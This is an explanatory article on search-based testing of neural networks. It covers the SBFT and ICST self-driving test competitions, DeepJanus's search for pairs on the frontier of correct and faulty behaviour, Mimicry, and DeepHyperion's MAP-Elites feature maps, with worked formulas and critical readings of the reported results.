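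The tools differ in both search method and encoding, so the table does not isolate the effect of the encoding. However, the share of valid roads from a learned encoding can vary widely depending on how a tool uses it. Almost half of WOGAN's roads failed the validity check, compared with about 3% of AmbieGenVAE's.

A high share of valid roads doesn't guarantee useful tests. In 2023, all of EvoMBT's roads were valid, but they made BeamNG.AI leave its lane only 13.5 times per run, compared with 43.3 times for CRAG. In 2021, more than a quarter of Frenetic's roads were invalid, yet it was one of the two entries that caused at least ten times as many failures as the rest. In 2024, OptAngle produced 98% valid roads and caused 167 failures per run, but many of those failures were similar, and it came last of three in the final ranking, which rewarded diversity.

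BeamNG.AI, which is not a neural network, knows the shape of the whole road in advance and plans its path, so its failures are weak evidence about systems that steer by camera. In 2023 and 2024 the organisers also tested every tool with a DAVE-2 network driving at up to 25 kilometres per hour, and counted a failure when more than a tenth of the car was outside the lane. In the 2024 edition, OptAngle averaged 167 failures with BeamNG.AI but only 3 with DAVE-2, while CRAG averaged 16.8 with DAVE-2, the most of any entry. A generator that does well against one driver may therefore do poorly against another, even when nearly all its roads are valid.

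### From generating roads to choosing among them

The 2025 and 2026 competitions for self-driving cars set a different task. In *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) asked participants to select from existing tests. The benchmark is SensoDat, a collection of 32,580 tests from three road generators, according to the organisers' slides, *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition*. The measures include the time a tool takes, the share of its selected tests that reveal a fault and the diversity of the selection. They don't include a count of invalid roads, because participants don't generate roads.

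In 2026 the task became prioritisation, which means putting all the tests in an order that reveals failures early. The main measure is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For n tests, of which m fail, it equals

APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the failing tests) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

With ten tests and two failures, APFD is 0.90 if the failing tests come first and second, and 0.50 if they come fifth and sixth. Random ordering also averages about 0.50.

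*SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) had a single entry, ITEP4SDC. Its mean APFD was 0.79, but only over the 5,941 of 41,600 test suites that it managed to order. Four new tools entered the sister competition, described in *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026). RoadFury had the best mean APFD, 0.80, and handled every suite. Its orderings reached the first failing road after an average of 52 seconds of simulation, compared with 146 seconds for random ordering. RTE4SDC scored 0.77 and KSERESNET 0.62, and both also handled every suite. EagleSemble scored 0.78 but completed only 14.5% of its suites.

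These tools rank roads before anyone simulates them again. KSERESNET, for example, uses the sequence of waypoints, and EagleSemble uses geometric features of the road. Their scores suggest that much of a road's difficulty can be predicted from its shape, at least for roads from the three generators that produced the benchmark. A check on the input model could therefore reject bad roads and also choose which good ones to simulate first. The tester would still need a rule about sharp bends, because APFD gives the same credit for a failure on an ordinary curve as for one on a bend that no engineer would build.

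## How DeepJanus searches for the boundary between correct and wrong behaviour

DeepJanus looks for the point where a system starts to fail, whereas most failure-seeking generators push the system as far into failure as they can. It searches for pairs of similar inputs, one of which the system handles correctly and the other wrongly. Riccio and Tonella call the set of these pairs the frontier of behaviours. For a digit classifier, a pair might be two almost identical 5s, one of which the network reads as a 5 and the other as a 6. For a self-driving car, it might be two roads that differ slightly in one bend, where the car keeps its lane on the first road and leaves it on the second.

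Developers then inspect the misbehaving inputs to see whether they fall within the validity domain, which is the set of inputs the requirements cover. The system passes if the whole frontier lies outside this domain, and any frontier input inside it counts as a deficiency. Riccio and Tonella expect a good classifier to misread a 5 only once it has become unreadable or turned into another digit, and a poor one to misread clearly legible 5s.

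DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. The pairs are meant to keep the search near the validity domain, because a generator that searches for single failures can go far past the frontier, to inputs no requirement covers.

### The appeal to the safety standard

Riccio and Tonella motivate their test with ISO/PAS 21448, which requires showing that unsafe situations are implausible. Finding those situations by hand is hard for a network because its behaviour doesn't break down into logical conditions that an engineer could check one by one. DeepJanus would generate the situations, and engineers would judge how plausible they are.

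That specification dates from 2019. ISO replaced it in 2022 with *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which sets the goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits in the system's performance. ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Developers choose an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per X kilometres based on traffic statistics, and evaluate the remaining risk separately for known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

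DeepJanus can add to the known scenarios by finding realistic roads on which the car leaves its lane, which are useful evidence for evaluating those scenarios. But risk depends on both probability and harm, and a road's implausibility concerns only probability. DeepJanus does not estimate how often a car would meet a given road or how much harm would follow. Scenarios that the search misses remain unknown and need other evidence.

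The 2022 edition also makes it harder to dismiss failures outside the validity domain as irrelevant to the system's reliability, as Riccio and Tonella do. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and one of ISO's examples is a driver who activates an automated system outside the conditions specified in the manual. If drivers can be expected to switch on lane keeping on a mountain road, the manufacturer has to consider what happens in a hairpin, even if the requirements exclude hairpins. ISO is revising the standard again and had a working draft in July 2026.

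### How the search scores a pair

Each individual in DeepJanus's population is a pair of inputs, m₁ and m₂. DeepJanus runs the system on both and gives each input an evaluation score, which is positive if the system behaves as expected and negative if it misbehaves.

For a digit, the score is

eval = confidence in the expected digit − highest confidence in any other digit

The confidences come from softmax, the last step of the network, which turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. The score therefore lies between −1 and 1.

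For a road, the score is

eval = min(w/2 − d)

where w is the width of the lane, d is the distance between the car and the centre of the lane, and the minimum is over the whole drive. Suppose the lane is 4 metres wide. A car that strays at most 1.7 metres from the centre scores 0.3, and one that strays 2.1 metres scores −0.1. DeepJanus measures d from the car's centre of mass, so a car can have two wheels over the line and still get a positive score.

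One fitness function, which the search minimises, measures how close the pair is to the frontier:

f₂ = eval(m₁) × eval(m₂) if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise

The product is positive when the system handles both inputs correctly or fails on both. It shrinks as either input approaches the frontier where the behaviour changes, so the search can reach the frontier from either side. A pair that straddles the frontier gets −1, the best possible value, however far apart its two scores are.

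The other fitness function, which the search maximises, rewards variety:

f₁ = spars(x, A) − k × dist(m₁, m₂)

Here x is the pair, and A is the archive, a list of the frontier pairs found so far. Sparseness, spars(x, A), is the distance from x to the nearest pair in the archive. To measure the distance between two pairs, DeepJanus matches their members in both possible ways, averages the two distances in each matching and takes the smaller average. Riccio and Tonella added sparseness after preliminary runs in which the search got stuck and covered only a tiny part of the frontier.

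The second term of f₁ penalises pairs whose members differ too much. For digits, dist is the Euclidean distance between the images, the square root of the summed squared differences in brightness over all 784 pixels. For roads, it is a weighted Levenshtein distance, which measures how much editing it takes to turn one sequence of road points and angles into another. Riccio and Tonella set the penalty's weight, k, to 0.1 for digits and 0.01 for roads, so similarity within a pair counts for much less than distance from the archive.

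### One pair in numbers

The table follows an invented pair that starts from a 5. The two numbers in each confidence column are the network's confidence in 5 and its highest confidence in any other digit.

| Stage | Confidences for m₁ | Confidences for m₂ | eval(m₁) | eval(m₂) | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.97, 0.02 | 0.95, 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.874 |
| Many mutations later | 0.60, 0.35 | 0.52, 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
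| After one more mutation of m₂ | 0.60, 0.35 | 0.43, 0.51 | 0.25 | −0.08 | −1 |

The last mutation makes the network misclassify m₂, so the pair is on the frontier. If a later mutation made the network misclassify m₁ too, with a score of −0.05, the product would be 0.004. This is worse than −1, so selection would favour pairs that still straddle the frontier.

Suppose the two images, m₁ and m₂, are 0.8 apart and the nearest archived pair is y₁ and y₂. If m₁ is 5.0 from y₁ and m₂ is 5.4 from y₂, the average distance is 5.2. If the other matching gives distances of 5.6 and 5.2, the average is 5.4. The sparseness is the smaller average, 5.2, so with k = 0.1, f₁ = 5.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 5.12. With k = 1, f₁ would be 4.4.

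A second pair with f₁ = 6.0 and f₂ = 0.03 is more unusual but has not reached the frontier. Neither pair dominates the other, so both can stay in the population.

### One generation of the search

DeepJanus builds on NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm for problems with several fitness functions. To create the first population, it copies each seed twice and mutates one of the copies. The system must handle every seed correctly. Each generation then has five steps:

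1. DeepJanus holds tournaments between two pairs at a time to choose the parents. The pair on the better Pareto front wins. If both are on the same front, the winner is the one with fewer close neighbours in fitness values.
2. It copies the winners and mutates one member of each copy.
3. It repopulates, which means replacing pairs whose seed already has a pair in the archive. The replacements come from seeds that have not yet produced one.
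4. It runs the system on the new inputs and offers every pair that straddles the frontier to the archive.
5. It selects the next population from the parents and offspring together.

A new pair enters the archive if its distance from the nearest archived pair exceeds a threshold, which was 4 for digits and 35 for roads. The pair in the example has a distance of 5.2, so it enters. If the distance were 3.1, the pair would compete with its neighbour for one place, and DeepJanus would keep the pair whose members were more similar. The final archive is the reported frontier, so the threshold also determines how many pairs the developers have to inspect. Riccio and Tonella advise starting slightly above the smallest distance in a random set of diverse inputs and adjusting the threshold until the archive has a suitable size.

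Repopulation stops once every seed has produced a frontier pair. In an earlier version of the paper (January 2020), Riccio and Tonella described a different rule, under which repopulation replaced a random number of the most dominated pairs and, once every seed had succeeded, continued with randomly chosen seeds. A comment in the published algorithm still describes this old rule, which could mislead anyone reimplementing the tool.

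### Nothing ties a pair to its seed

Neither fitness function includes the distance between a pair and its seed. Small mutations, constraints that exclude some inputs, and the lack of any reward in f₂ for moving further into failure all limit this distance to some extent. But a pair can also move along the frontier, with one member on each side, and sparseness rewards this whenever it takes the pair away from those in the archive. Repopulation doesn't fully prevent this movement, because it removes the parents from a successful seed but leaves their newly mutated offspring in the population.

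The correctly classified partner in a pair does not guarantee that either input is valid. It shows that the network still gives the expected output for a similar input, but a network can classify a shape as a "5" when nobody would call it a 5, so both inputs can be outside the validity domain. Riccio and Tonella give an example of an unrecognisable shape whose similar-looking partner the network still classified correctly.

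A tester could add a penalty to f₁ for distance from the seed, or reject any input beyond a set distance. This would make the failures easier to trust, but the search would no longer show how far an input can move from the seed before the system fails.

### What people and the highway guideline accepted

In their 2020 experiment, Riccio and Tonella compared the good and poor versions of the digit classifier and of the driving network. They ran DeepJanus ten times on each version. As seeds, they used 100 correctly classified 5s for the classifier and 12 roads on which the car kept its lane for the driving network. They report similar results for other digits.

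For the survey of digits, Riccio and Tonella ran the tool on every digit class and selected 90 misclassified images for each classifier. They sorted the images by distance from a printed digit and sampled across the whole range, so that the survey covered both mild and severe changes. Twenty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, named the digits and rated their confidence from −2 to 2, with one person per image. Riccio and Tonella counted a road as valid if its tightest bend met the highway guideline.

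| Version tested | Frontier inputs judged | Valid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good digit classifier | 90 | 69 | 77% |
| Poor digit classifier | 90 | 82 | 91% |
| Good driver | 142 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Poor driver | 229 | 56 | 24% |

The differences between good and poor versions are statistically significant for both tasks (p = 0.014 for digits and far below 0.001 for roads). People were also less sure of the good classifier's frontier digits, with an average confidence of 0.46 in those they recognised correctly, compared with 1.52 for the poor classifier's. The only valid road on the good driver's frontier met the 47-foot guideline by less than 5 inches.

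The results for roads fit the theory well, but those for digits fit it less well. Both classifiers fail the stated criterion. Even for the good one, people could still read more than three quarters of the frontier digits. Riccio and Tonella conclude more cautiously that the valid inputs on a good system's frontier are challenging even for people. This is reasonable, but it makes the criterion a matter of degree rather than a pass-or-fail test.

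In the digit survey, an image also counts as invalid if the person reads it as another digit. Riccio and Tonella's 2022 human study distinguishes such images from unrecognisable ones.

### The size of the frontier

A good system should tolerate larger changes, so its frontier should lie further from ordinary inputs. Riccio and Tonella measure this with the radius, the average distance between the frontier inputs and a simple reference input. The reference for a digit is the same digit in Freestyle Script, a font that resembles handwriting, and the reference for a road is a straight road. The inner radius uses the input in each pair that the system handles correctly, and the outer radius uses the input on which it misbehaves.

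| Tool and inputs | Radius | Good version | Poor version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus, digits | Inner | 10.575 | 10.284 | 0.0003 |
| DeepJanus, digits | Outer | 10.597 | 10.328 | 0.0006 |
| DeepJanus, roads | Inner | 55.97 | 52.85 | 0.018 |
| DeepJanus, roads | Outer | 57.24 | 55.57 | 0.093 |
| DLFuzz, digits | Outer | 9.889 | 9.976 | 0.385 |

Riccio and Tonella conclude that the radius is significantly larger for the better system, but this holds for only three of DeepJanus's four comparisons. In the fourth, the outer radius for roads, the p-value is 0.093, above their own threshold of 0.05. The difference is in the expected direction, but ten runs per version are too few to rule out chance.

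The differences for digits are significant but small. The two outer radii differ by 0.27, or 2.6%, although one classifier makes about 18 times as many errors as the other on the test set. One likely reason is that ordinary handwriting is already far from the font, so a large part of each radius does not come from the search. Riccio and Tonella do not report the radius of the unaltered seeds, which would show how much of the distance DeepJanus added.

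Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how different two digits look. Suppose a digit contains a white vertical stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 high, on a black background. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels off and another 20 on. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this gives a distance of √40, or about 6.3, though a person would hardly notice the change. Closing a gap of 6 pixels could turn a 5 into a 6, but gives a distance of only √6, or about 2.4. The archive threshold of 4 lies between these distances, so DeepJanus would treat the shifted stroke as a new kind of input and the closed gap as a near-duplicate.

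Human judgement gives stronger evidence that the frontiers differ. Riccio and Tonella showed people one input from each version's frontier and asked which digit was easier to recognise or which road was easier to drive. Two people judged each pair. For digits, both chose the poor system's input in 77 cases and the good system's in 4, and they disagreed in 19. For roads, the counts were 79, 9 and 12. The paper's success rates of 95% and 89% exclude the disagreements.

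These answers add up to 100 comparisons per system, but the survey design gives only 90 without the ten attention checks. Even if the totals include those checks, whose answers were meant to be obvious, the results would still clearly favour the conclusion that a developer comparing two frontiers side by side can usually tell which system is better.

### The comparison with DLFuzz

DLFuzz also starts from seeds and looks for inputs close to the boundary, so Riccio and Tonella chose it for comparison. It changes pixels by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that most increases a score. The score depends partly on how far the image has moved from its seed. Riccio and Tonella gave DLFuzz the same 5s as DeepJanus and used the settings its developers had reported as best.

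DLFuzz's radius did not distinguish the good classifier from the poor one. It was even slightly larger for the poor one, though the difference is well within chance. DeepJanus's outer radius was larger than DLFuzz's by 7% for the good classifier and 4% for the poor one, and both differences are highly significant.

Riccio and Tonella take the larger radius as a sign that DeepJanus explores the frontier more thoroughly. The larger radius shows that DeepJanus moves further from the reference digit, as expected of a tool with no limit on distance from the seed. It does not show that the inputs are more varied, because a hundred copies of one distant digit would also have a large radius. The average distance between the frontier inputs would measure variety better. The more convincing result is that DeepJanus's radius changes with the quality of the classifier, while DLFuzz's does not.

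### Whether a frontier outside the domain shows an adequate system

A valid input on the frontier is good evidence of a deficiency if its expected output is still correct. If DeepJanus finds no valid failures, that is much weaker evidence that the system has none, because the search may have missed them.

DeepJanus can miss valid failures. A road run creates 12 offspring in each of 100 generations, so it tries only about 1,200 mutated roads, plus those that repopulation adds. The archive can also discard a valid failure. If the distance between a valid pair and an invalid pair is within the threshold, the archive keeps the pair whose members are more similar, whether or not it is valid.

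DeepJanus may miss a small pocket of failures surrounded by inputs that the system handles correctly, because it starts only from seeds that the system gets right and searches outward until the behaviour changes. The good digit classifier misreads 89 ordinary images in the MNIST test set, and DeepJanus cannot use these as seeds.

The input model also limits what the search can find, because it varies only the shape of the road. If the car fails only on impossibly tight bends, it can handle the shape of reasonable roads on a clear day. But it may still leave its lane on a gentle curve in fog, and running the search for more generations would not reveal this.

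Riccio and Tonella address some of these concerns. They tried other reference inputs and reached the same conclusions. They took their distance measures and evaluation scores from earlier research and did not tune them to the two tasks. They chose two very different systems, but accept that the results may not carry over to others and call for further studies. This makes the comparison between good and poor versions more credible. But trying other reference inputs does not test the choice of distance measure, and Riccio and Tonella do not address failures that the search never reaches.

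DeepJanus is therefore better suited to finding deficiencies in a system or comparing two versions of it than to approving it. To approve a system, developers would need more evidence, such as tests on a representative sample of real inputs, and an estimate of how likely the remaining failures are to occur in use.

### Aiming at one boundary at a time

DeepJanus accepts any wrong answer, so a 5 may change toward a 6, a 9 or a 3. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that aims at one other class. Mimicry targets the class with the network's second-highest confidence, and can switch if another boundary is closer.

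The tool has no input model. It uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network that describes an image by a vector with several layers. The first layers mostly control overall shape, later ones texture, and the last ones colour. Mimicry generates one image of the original class and one of the target class, then mixes their vectors layer by layer. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights of the mixture to minimise

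|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the network's confidences in the two classes. Confidences of 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02, while 0.70 and 0.25 give 0.47. A second objective rewards mixtures with unusual weights.

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with DeepJanus and SINVAD on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). All the tools tested the same type of network, with a limit of 15,000 predictions for each boundary input. In the version published in October 2025, they report that Mimicry's inputs were up to 25 times closer than those of the other tools to the theoretical boundary, where two classes each have a confidence of exactly 0.5.

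Mimicry got significantly closer to the boundary than DeepJanus on all three datasets. Weißl and colleagues attribute this to DeepJanus's input model, which they consider too coarse for fine adjustments. Its fitness function may be just as important. A pair gets −1 whether its scores are 0.25 and −0.08 or 0.01 and −0.01, so once the pair straddles the boundary, the function doesn't reward bringing the confidences closer to equality.

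The human evaluation is more informative about test quality. About 20 people per dataset looked at ten randomly chosen images from each tool and selected every class they could recognise. The table combines their answers with the escape ratio, which is the share of inputs for which the original class was no longer among the network's top two predictions.

| Dataset and tool | Recognised as any class | Recognised as the original class | Escape ratio |
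|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mimicry | 96.5% | 46.0% | 0% |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 83.0% | 69.0% | 2% |
| FashionMNIST, Mimicry | 94.4% | 41.7% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST, DeepJanus | 81.6% | 26.6% | 13% |
| SVHN, Mimicry | 86.5% | 24.0% | 1% |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 79.0% | 32.8% | 28% |

More of Mimicry's images were recognisable on every dataset. The published abstract gives an advantage in validity of up to 36%, but this figure matches the comparison with SINVAD on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs for which DeepJanus has no input model. Mimicry's largest relative advantage over DeepJanus is about 16%, on MNIST.

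DeepJanus kept the original class more often than Mimicry on both digit datasets. On MNIST, 42% of Mimicry's images looked like the target class to people, compared with 9% of DeepJanus's. Mimicry's images are therefore well suited to studying how a network divides ambiguous cases between two classes. When a network misclassifies a DeepJanus digit, the result is more likely to be a real error.

DeepJanus's running time depends on the images. For 15,000 iterations on MNIST, DeepJanus took about 4 seconds and Mimicry took 79. On SVHN, Mimicry's time hardly changed, but DeepJanus's rose to an average of 105 seconds and varied greatly between inputs. DeepJanus's mutations rely on certain patterns in the traced outline, and when a house number lacks them, the tool repeatedly attempts mutations that have no effect.

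## How DeepHyperion fills a map of input features

DeepJanus returns a list of frontier pairs, and developers have to work out for themselves what the failing inputs have in common. DeepHyperion, which Zohdinasab and colleagues presented in 2021, arranges its tests on a grid called the feature map. Each axis is a feature, a property that a person can interpret and a metric can measure, such as how bold a digit is or how many turns a road has. Each cell holds the worst test that the search has found with those feature values, either one on which the system fails or, if the search has found none, the one that came closest to a failure.

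DeepHyperion changes digits and roads through the same input models as DeepJanus and draws its shifts from the same ranges. The two tools differ in how they select the inputs they keep.

### MAP-Elites

DeepHyperion's search is a version of MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune developed in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) for design problems such as building robots. An ordinary optimiser looking for the fastest robot returns a single robot, whereas MAP-Elites returns the fastest robot it can find for every combination of height and weight, including tall, heavy robots that would never be the fastest overall. Mouret and Clune call this illumination because it shows how good a solution can be in each part of the feature space. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) classes MAP-Elites as a form of quality-diversity search, a family of methods that look for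 a collection of solutions that are each good and differ from one another.

The user supplies a fitness function, chooses the features and divides the range of each feature into intervals, which gives the cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It generates some random solutions, measures their features and fitness, and puts each one in its cell. If two belong in the same cell, it keeps the better one.
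2. It picks a filled cell at random, copies the solution there and changes the copy.
3. It measures the features and fitness of the new solution.
4. It puts the new solution in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution. Otherwise it discards the new solution.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the time runs out.

A new solution competes only with the solution already in its cell, which may not be its parent's cell. Mouret and Clune consider this a strength because the easiest way to find a good solution for one cell may be to change a solution from a distant cell.

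DeepHyperion has to change digits at random because a tester can measure a digit's features but can't set them directly. Many different shapes of a 5 have 100 light pixels and the same tilt, and those values don't determine which shapes the network misreads. The search therefore has to make a digit first, then measure its features to find its place on the map.

Mouret and Clune point out that a cell can stay empty either because no solution has those features or because the search failed to find one. A digit with five light pixels and long gaps between many separate strokes, for example, probably cannot exist. An empty cell in the middle of a map may instead be a gap in the testing, but the map does not show which reason applies.

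### The version for testing

DeepHyperion starts from valid seeds, either digits from the MNIST test set or random roads that meet the constraints. MAP-Elites instead starts from random solutions, which for digits would mean random outlines. DeepHyperion measures the features of each seed and builds the first population greedily. It picks one seed at random, then keeps adding seeds that are far from those already chosen in Manhattan distance (the number of columns plus the number of rows between two cells).

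In the 2021 experiment, this selection removed few of the digit seeds, keeping 800 of 900. For roads, it kept 24 of 40.

The main loop then follows MAP-Elites. DeepHyperion picks a filled cell at random, mutates the input there until it passes the validity checks, and runs the system on it. The fitness is DeepJanus's evaluation score, which is negative when the system fails. DeepHyperion minimises this score, so a new input replaces the one in its cell if it scores lower.

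Suppose a cell holds a 5 with a score of 0.30, which means the network still classifies it correctly. A mutant in the same cell with a score of 0.12 replaces it. DeepHyperion discards a second mutant because its score, 0.20, is higher than 0.12. A third mutant scores −0.40, which means the network misclassifies it, and it replaces the one that scored 0.12.

Every filled cell is equally likely to supply the next parent, whatever its score. This keeps the search from spending all its time near the first failures it finds.

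### From a feature value to a cell

During the search, DeepHyperion computes the position of an input on each axis as

xᵢ = ⌊αᵢ · fᵢ⌋

where fᵢ is the value of feature i, αᵢ is a constant and the brackets mean rounding down. The tester sets αᵢ to the desired number of cells divided by the range the feature is likely to have. For 100 cells and values between 0 and 2, αᵢ is 50, and an input with a value of 1.27 goes into cell 63.

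The map has no cells at first and grows as inputs arrive. If the first input belongs at (2, 3) and the next at (5, 1), the map spans columns 2 to 5 and rows 1 to 3, which makes 12 cells, two of them filled. The constants stay fixed throughout. *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up about an improved version called DeepHyperion-CS, explains that a new scale would change which inputs share a cell, so the program would have to store every input and repeat all the competitions.

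Maps from different runs or tools can end up with different sizes. To compare them, DeepHyperion rescales the finished maps with

xᵢ′ = ⌊GS · (fᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)⌋

where GS is the number of cells per axis, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values of the feature in any of the maps.

Take a digit with a luminosity of 100 and a discontinuity of 10. Luminosity measures boldness by counting the pixels brighter than 127, and discontinuity adds up the distances between separate sections of the digit. If luminosity runs from 0 to 210, discontinuity runs from 0 to 41 and each axis has 25 cells, then

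- 25 × 10 / 41 = 6.10, which rounds down to 6, and
- 25 × 100 / 210 = 11.90, which rounds down to 11.

The digit goes into cell (6, 11), with discontinuity on the horizontal axis. This cell covers every digit with 93 to 100 light pixels and a discontinuity from 9.84 up to 11.48.

The inputs determine the range, so a single extreme digit can change the whole map. If one tool produced a digit with a discontinuity of 82, the digit in the example would move to column 3, and the digits that had been spread over 25 columns would occupy only 13. Cell counts are therefore comparable only within one experiment, where all the maps share the same limits.

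### Counting cells and measuring spread

Zohdinasab and colleagues evaluate a map by three kinds of measure, including the number of filled cells and the number of mapped misbehaviours. A filled cell contains at least one input, so the number of filled cells shows how much of the feature space the search has covered. Mapped misbehaviours are cells that contain at least one failing input. A hundred failing digits in one cell count as one mapped misbehaviour, so this number is harder to inflate with near-copies than a plain count of failures.

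Sparseness measures how widely the filled cells are spread. It is the average Manhattan distance from each filled cell to the filled cell furthest from it. A second version uses only cells with failures. For example, if three failures lie in cells (2, 3), (4, 3) and (10, 12), their furthest distances are 17, 15 and 17, so the sparseness is 16.3.

Sparseness is informative only alongside the number of cells, because finding another failure can lower it. Without the failure at (4, 3), the sparseness would be 17, which is higher than the score with it. A tool that finds two failures at opposite corners of the map scores higher than one that finds those two and fifty more in between. This problem arose in the follow-up's experiments on roads, where DeepJanus's few final results scored higher than DeepHyperion-CS's on two of three maps. Zohdinasab and colleagues explain there that a small number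 of failures in distant places inflates the measure.

### How likely a failure is in each cell

The finished map shows one input per cell, and if that input fails, the failure could be a rare accident. To find out whether inputs with those features usually fail, DeepHyperion also computes a misbehaviour probability for each cell, which is the proportion of failing inputs among all those the search generated there.

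With few inputs, this ratio is unreliable. The 2021 paper therefore adds Wilson's confidence interval, whose lower bound for a proportion p in n tests is

[p + z²/(2n) − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Zohdinasab and colleagues mark a cell as failure-prone if its probability is above 0.8 and the lower bound is above 0.65. They do not state their confidence level, but at the usual 95% the rule gives these results:

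| Failures | Tests in the cell | Probability | Lower bound | Marked as failure-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | No |
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.68 | Yes |
| 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | No |
| 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes |

Nine failures in ten tests and 18 in 20 both give a failure probability of 0.9, but only the larger sample meets the threshold. Even a cell where every test fails needs at least eight tests to meet it. Eight tests are easy to reach for digits, since the network needs only milliseconds for each. A driving simulation takes several minutes, so a ten-hour run can try a few hundred roads at most and is unlikely to put eight of them in many cells.

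Zohdinasab and colleagues combined several runs to get fuller maps. Their slides for the 2021 conference show one probability map per run and a final map that averages them. This average gives a run with one test the same weight as a run with twenty. If the only test in the first run fails and 10 out of 20 fail in the second, the average probability is 0.75, although only 11 of the 21 tests failed.

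The Wilson interval also assumes that tests are independent, which they are not in an evolutionary search. In DeepHyperion, many inputs in a cell are slightly shifted copies of the same parent, and if the parent fails, most of the copies probably will too. Twenty failures may therefore provide little more evidence than one, so the interval understates the real uncertainty.

### The 2021 experiment

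Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus and DLFuzz on the Keras digit classifier, and with DeepJanus alone on the DAVE-2 driving network. They gave each tool 30 one-hour runs on digits and 10 ten-hour runs on roads. All the digit runs started from images of 5s, though the paper reports similar results for other classes.

DeepHyperion must be given the map's axes before it starts, so each pair of features required a separate search. Each digit map used two of boldness, discontinuity and rotation. The road maps used pairs drawn from two structural features (the number of turns and the smallest bend radius) and two behavioural ones (the car's average lateral position in the lane and the variation of its steering angle). The table gives the average number of failing inputs per run.

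| Inputs and tool | Axes of the map | Failing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepHyperion | Rotation, boldness | 7,292 |
| Digits, DeepHyperion | Discontinuity, boldness | 2,658 |
| Digits, DeepHyperion | Rotation, discontinuity | 1,163 |
| Digits, DLFuzz | None | 111 |
| Digits, DeepJanus | None | 43 |
| Roads, DeepHyperion | Lateral position, turns | 213 |
| Roads, DeepHyperion | Lateral position, steering variation | 183 |
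| Roads, DeepHyperion | Lateral position, smallest radius | 161 |
| Roads, DeepHyperion | Turns, smallest radius | 143 |
| Roads, DeepHyperion | Turns, steering variation | 140 |
| Roads, DeepJanus | None | 5 |

The gap is smaller in distinct failures than in these totals. A map with 25 cells per axis has at most 625 cells, so most of the 7,292 digits must share a cell. DeepHyperion found 35 times as many failing roads as DeepJanus on the map of lateral position and steering variation, but those roads filled only about ten times as many cells (53.4 against 5.1).

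DeepHyperion had significantly more cells with failures than its competitors on all eight maps. For digits, it found failures in over 100 cells with every pair of features, and on the map of rotation and boldness it had over 250 more such cells than the next best tool. It also filled more cells on every map, up to eight times as many for digits. For roads, its best coverage was 111.8 cells, on the map of lateral position and steering variation, and on every road map it filled at least 47.7 more cells than DeepJanus.

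The failures were also more spread out, except on the road map of lateral position and turns, where the difference in sparseness from DeepJanus had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold.

### Reading the maps

A probability map uses darker shading for cells with a higher misbehaviour probability and a dark border for those that pass the Wilson rule. Cells are blank if the search never produced an input in them. The useful patterns are groups of neighbouring dark cells, because they show that failures continue over a range of feature values.

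On the digit maps, thin 5s were very likely to cause failures if they leaned to the left or had gaps in the stroke. Bold 5s caused failures when part of the figure closed into a circle. On the road maps, failures clustered where the car drove close to the edge of its lane and either kept changing its steering angle or was on a road with at least one very sharp bend.

The map of turns and smallest radius had no region of high probability. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioural features may therefore describe the conditions for failure better than structural ones. But lateral position is bound to correlate with failure, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of this result. Lateral position measures how far the car is from the middle of the lane, and a failure means that the car leaves its lane, so a car that drives near the edge for most of a road is already close to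 failing. A developer learns more from a region defined by the shape of the road, which is known before the drive begins.

The probabilities describe the inputs that the search generated, and the search favours inputs close to failure. A value of 0.9 for thin, left-leaning 5s therefore doesn't mean that the network misreads nine out of ten such digits in ordinary handwriting. In the follow-up, DeepHyperion-CS found failures in about 61 cells of the discontinuity and boldness map where the network had classified every training digit correctly. Zohdinasab and colleagues reasonably present these as newly discovered weaknesses. However, boldness and discontinuity alone did not cause the failures, so the generated digits must have differed in some other way from the training digits in the same cells.

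A feature map is therefore useful for finding possible explanations for failures, which a developer then has to test. For example, to check whether thin strokes cause failures, a developer could take correctly classified 5s, make their strokes thinner without changing anything else, and see how the accuracy changes.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The experiment measured how well each of the three tools filled a map, although only DeepHyperion is designed to fill one. The features on each map were also the ones DeepHyperion had used as its axes in that run, while the other tools received no information about them. DeepHyperion's lead shows that searching for coverage of certain features produces coverage of those features. A more demanding test would compare the tools on a feature that none of them had used, for instance by measuring how widely the digits from the rotation and boldness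 runs vary in discontinuity.

The tools also return different kinds of output. DeepJanus's archive left out near-duplicates, leaving 43 failing digits, whereas DeepHyperion's total of 7,292 was not filtered in a comparable way.

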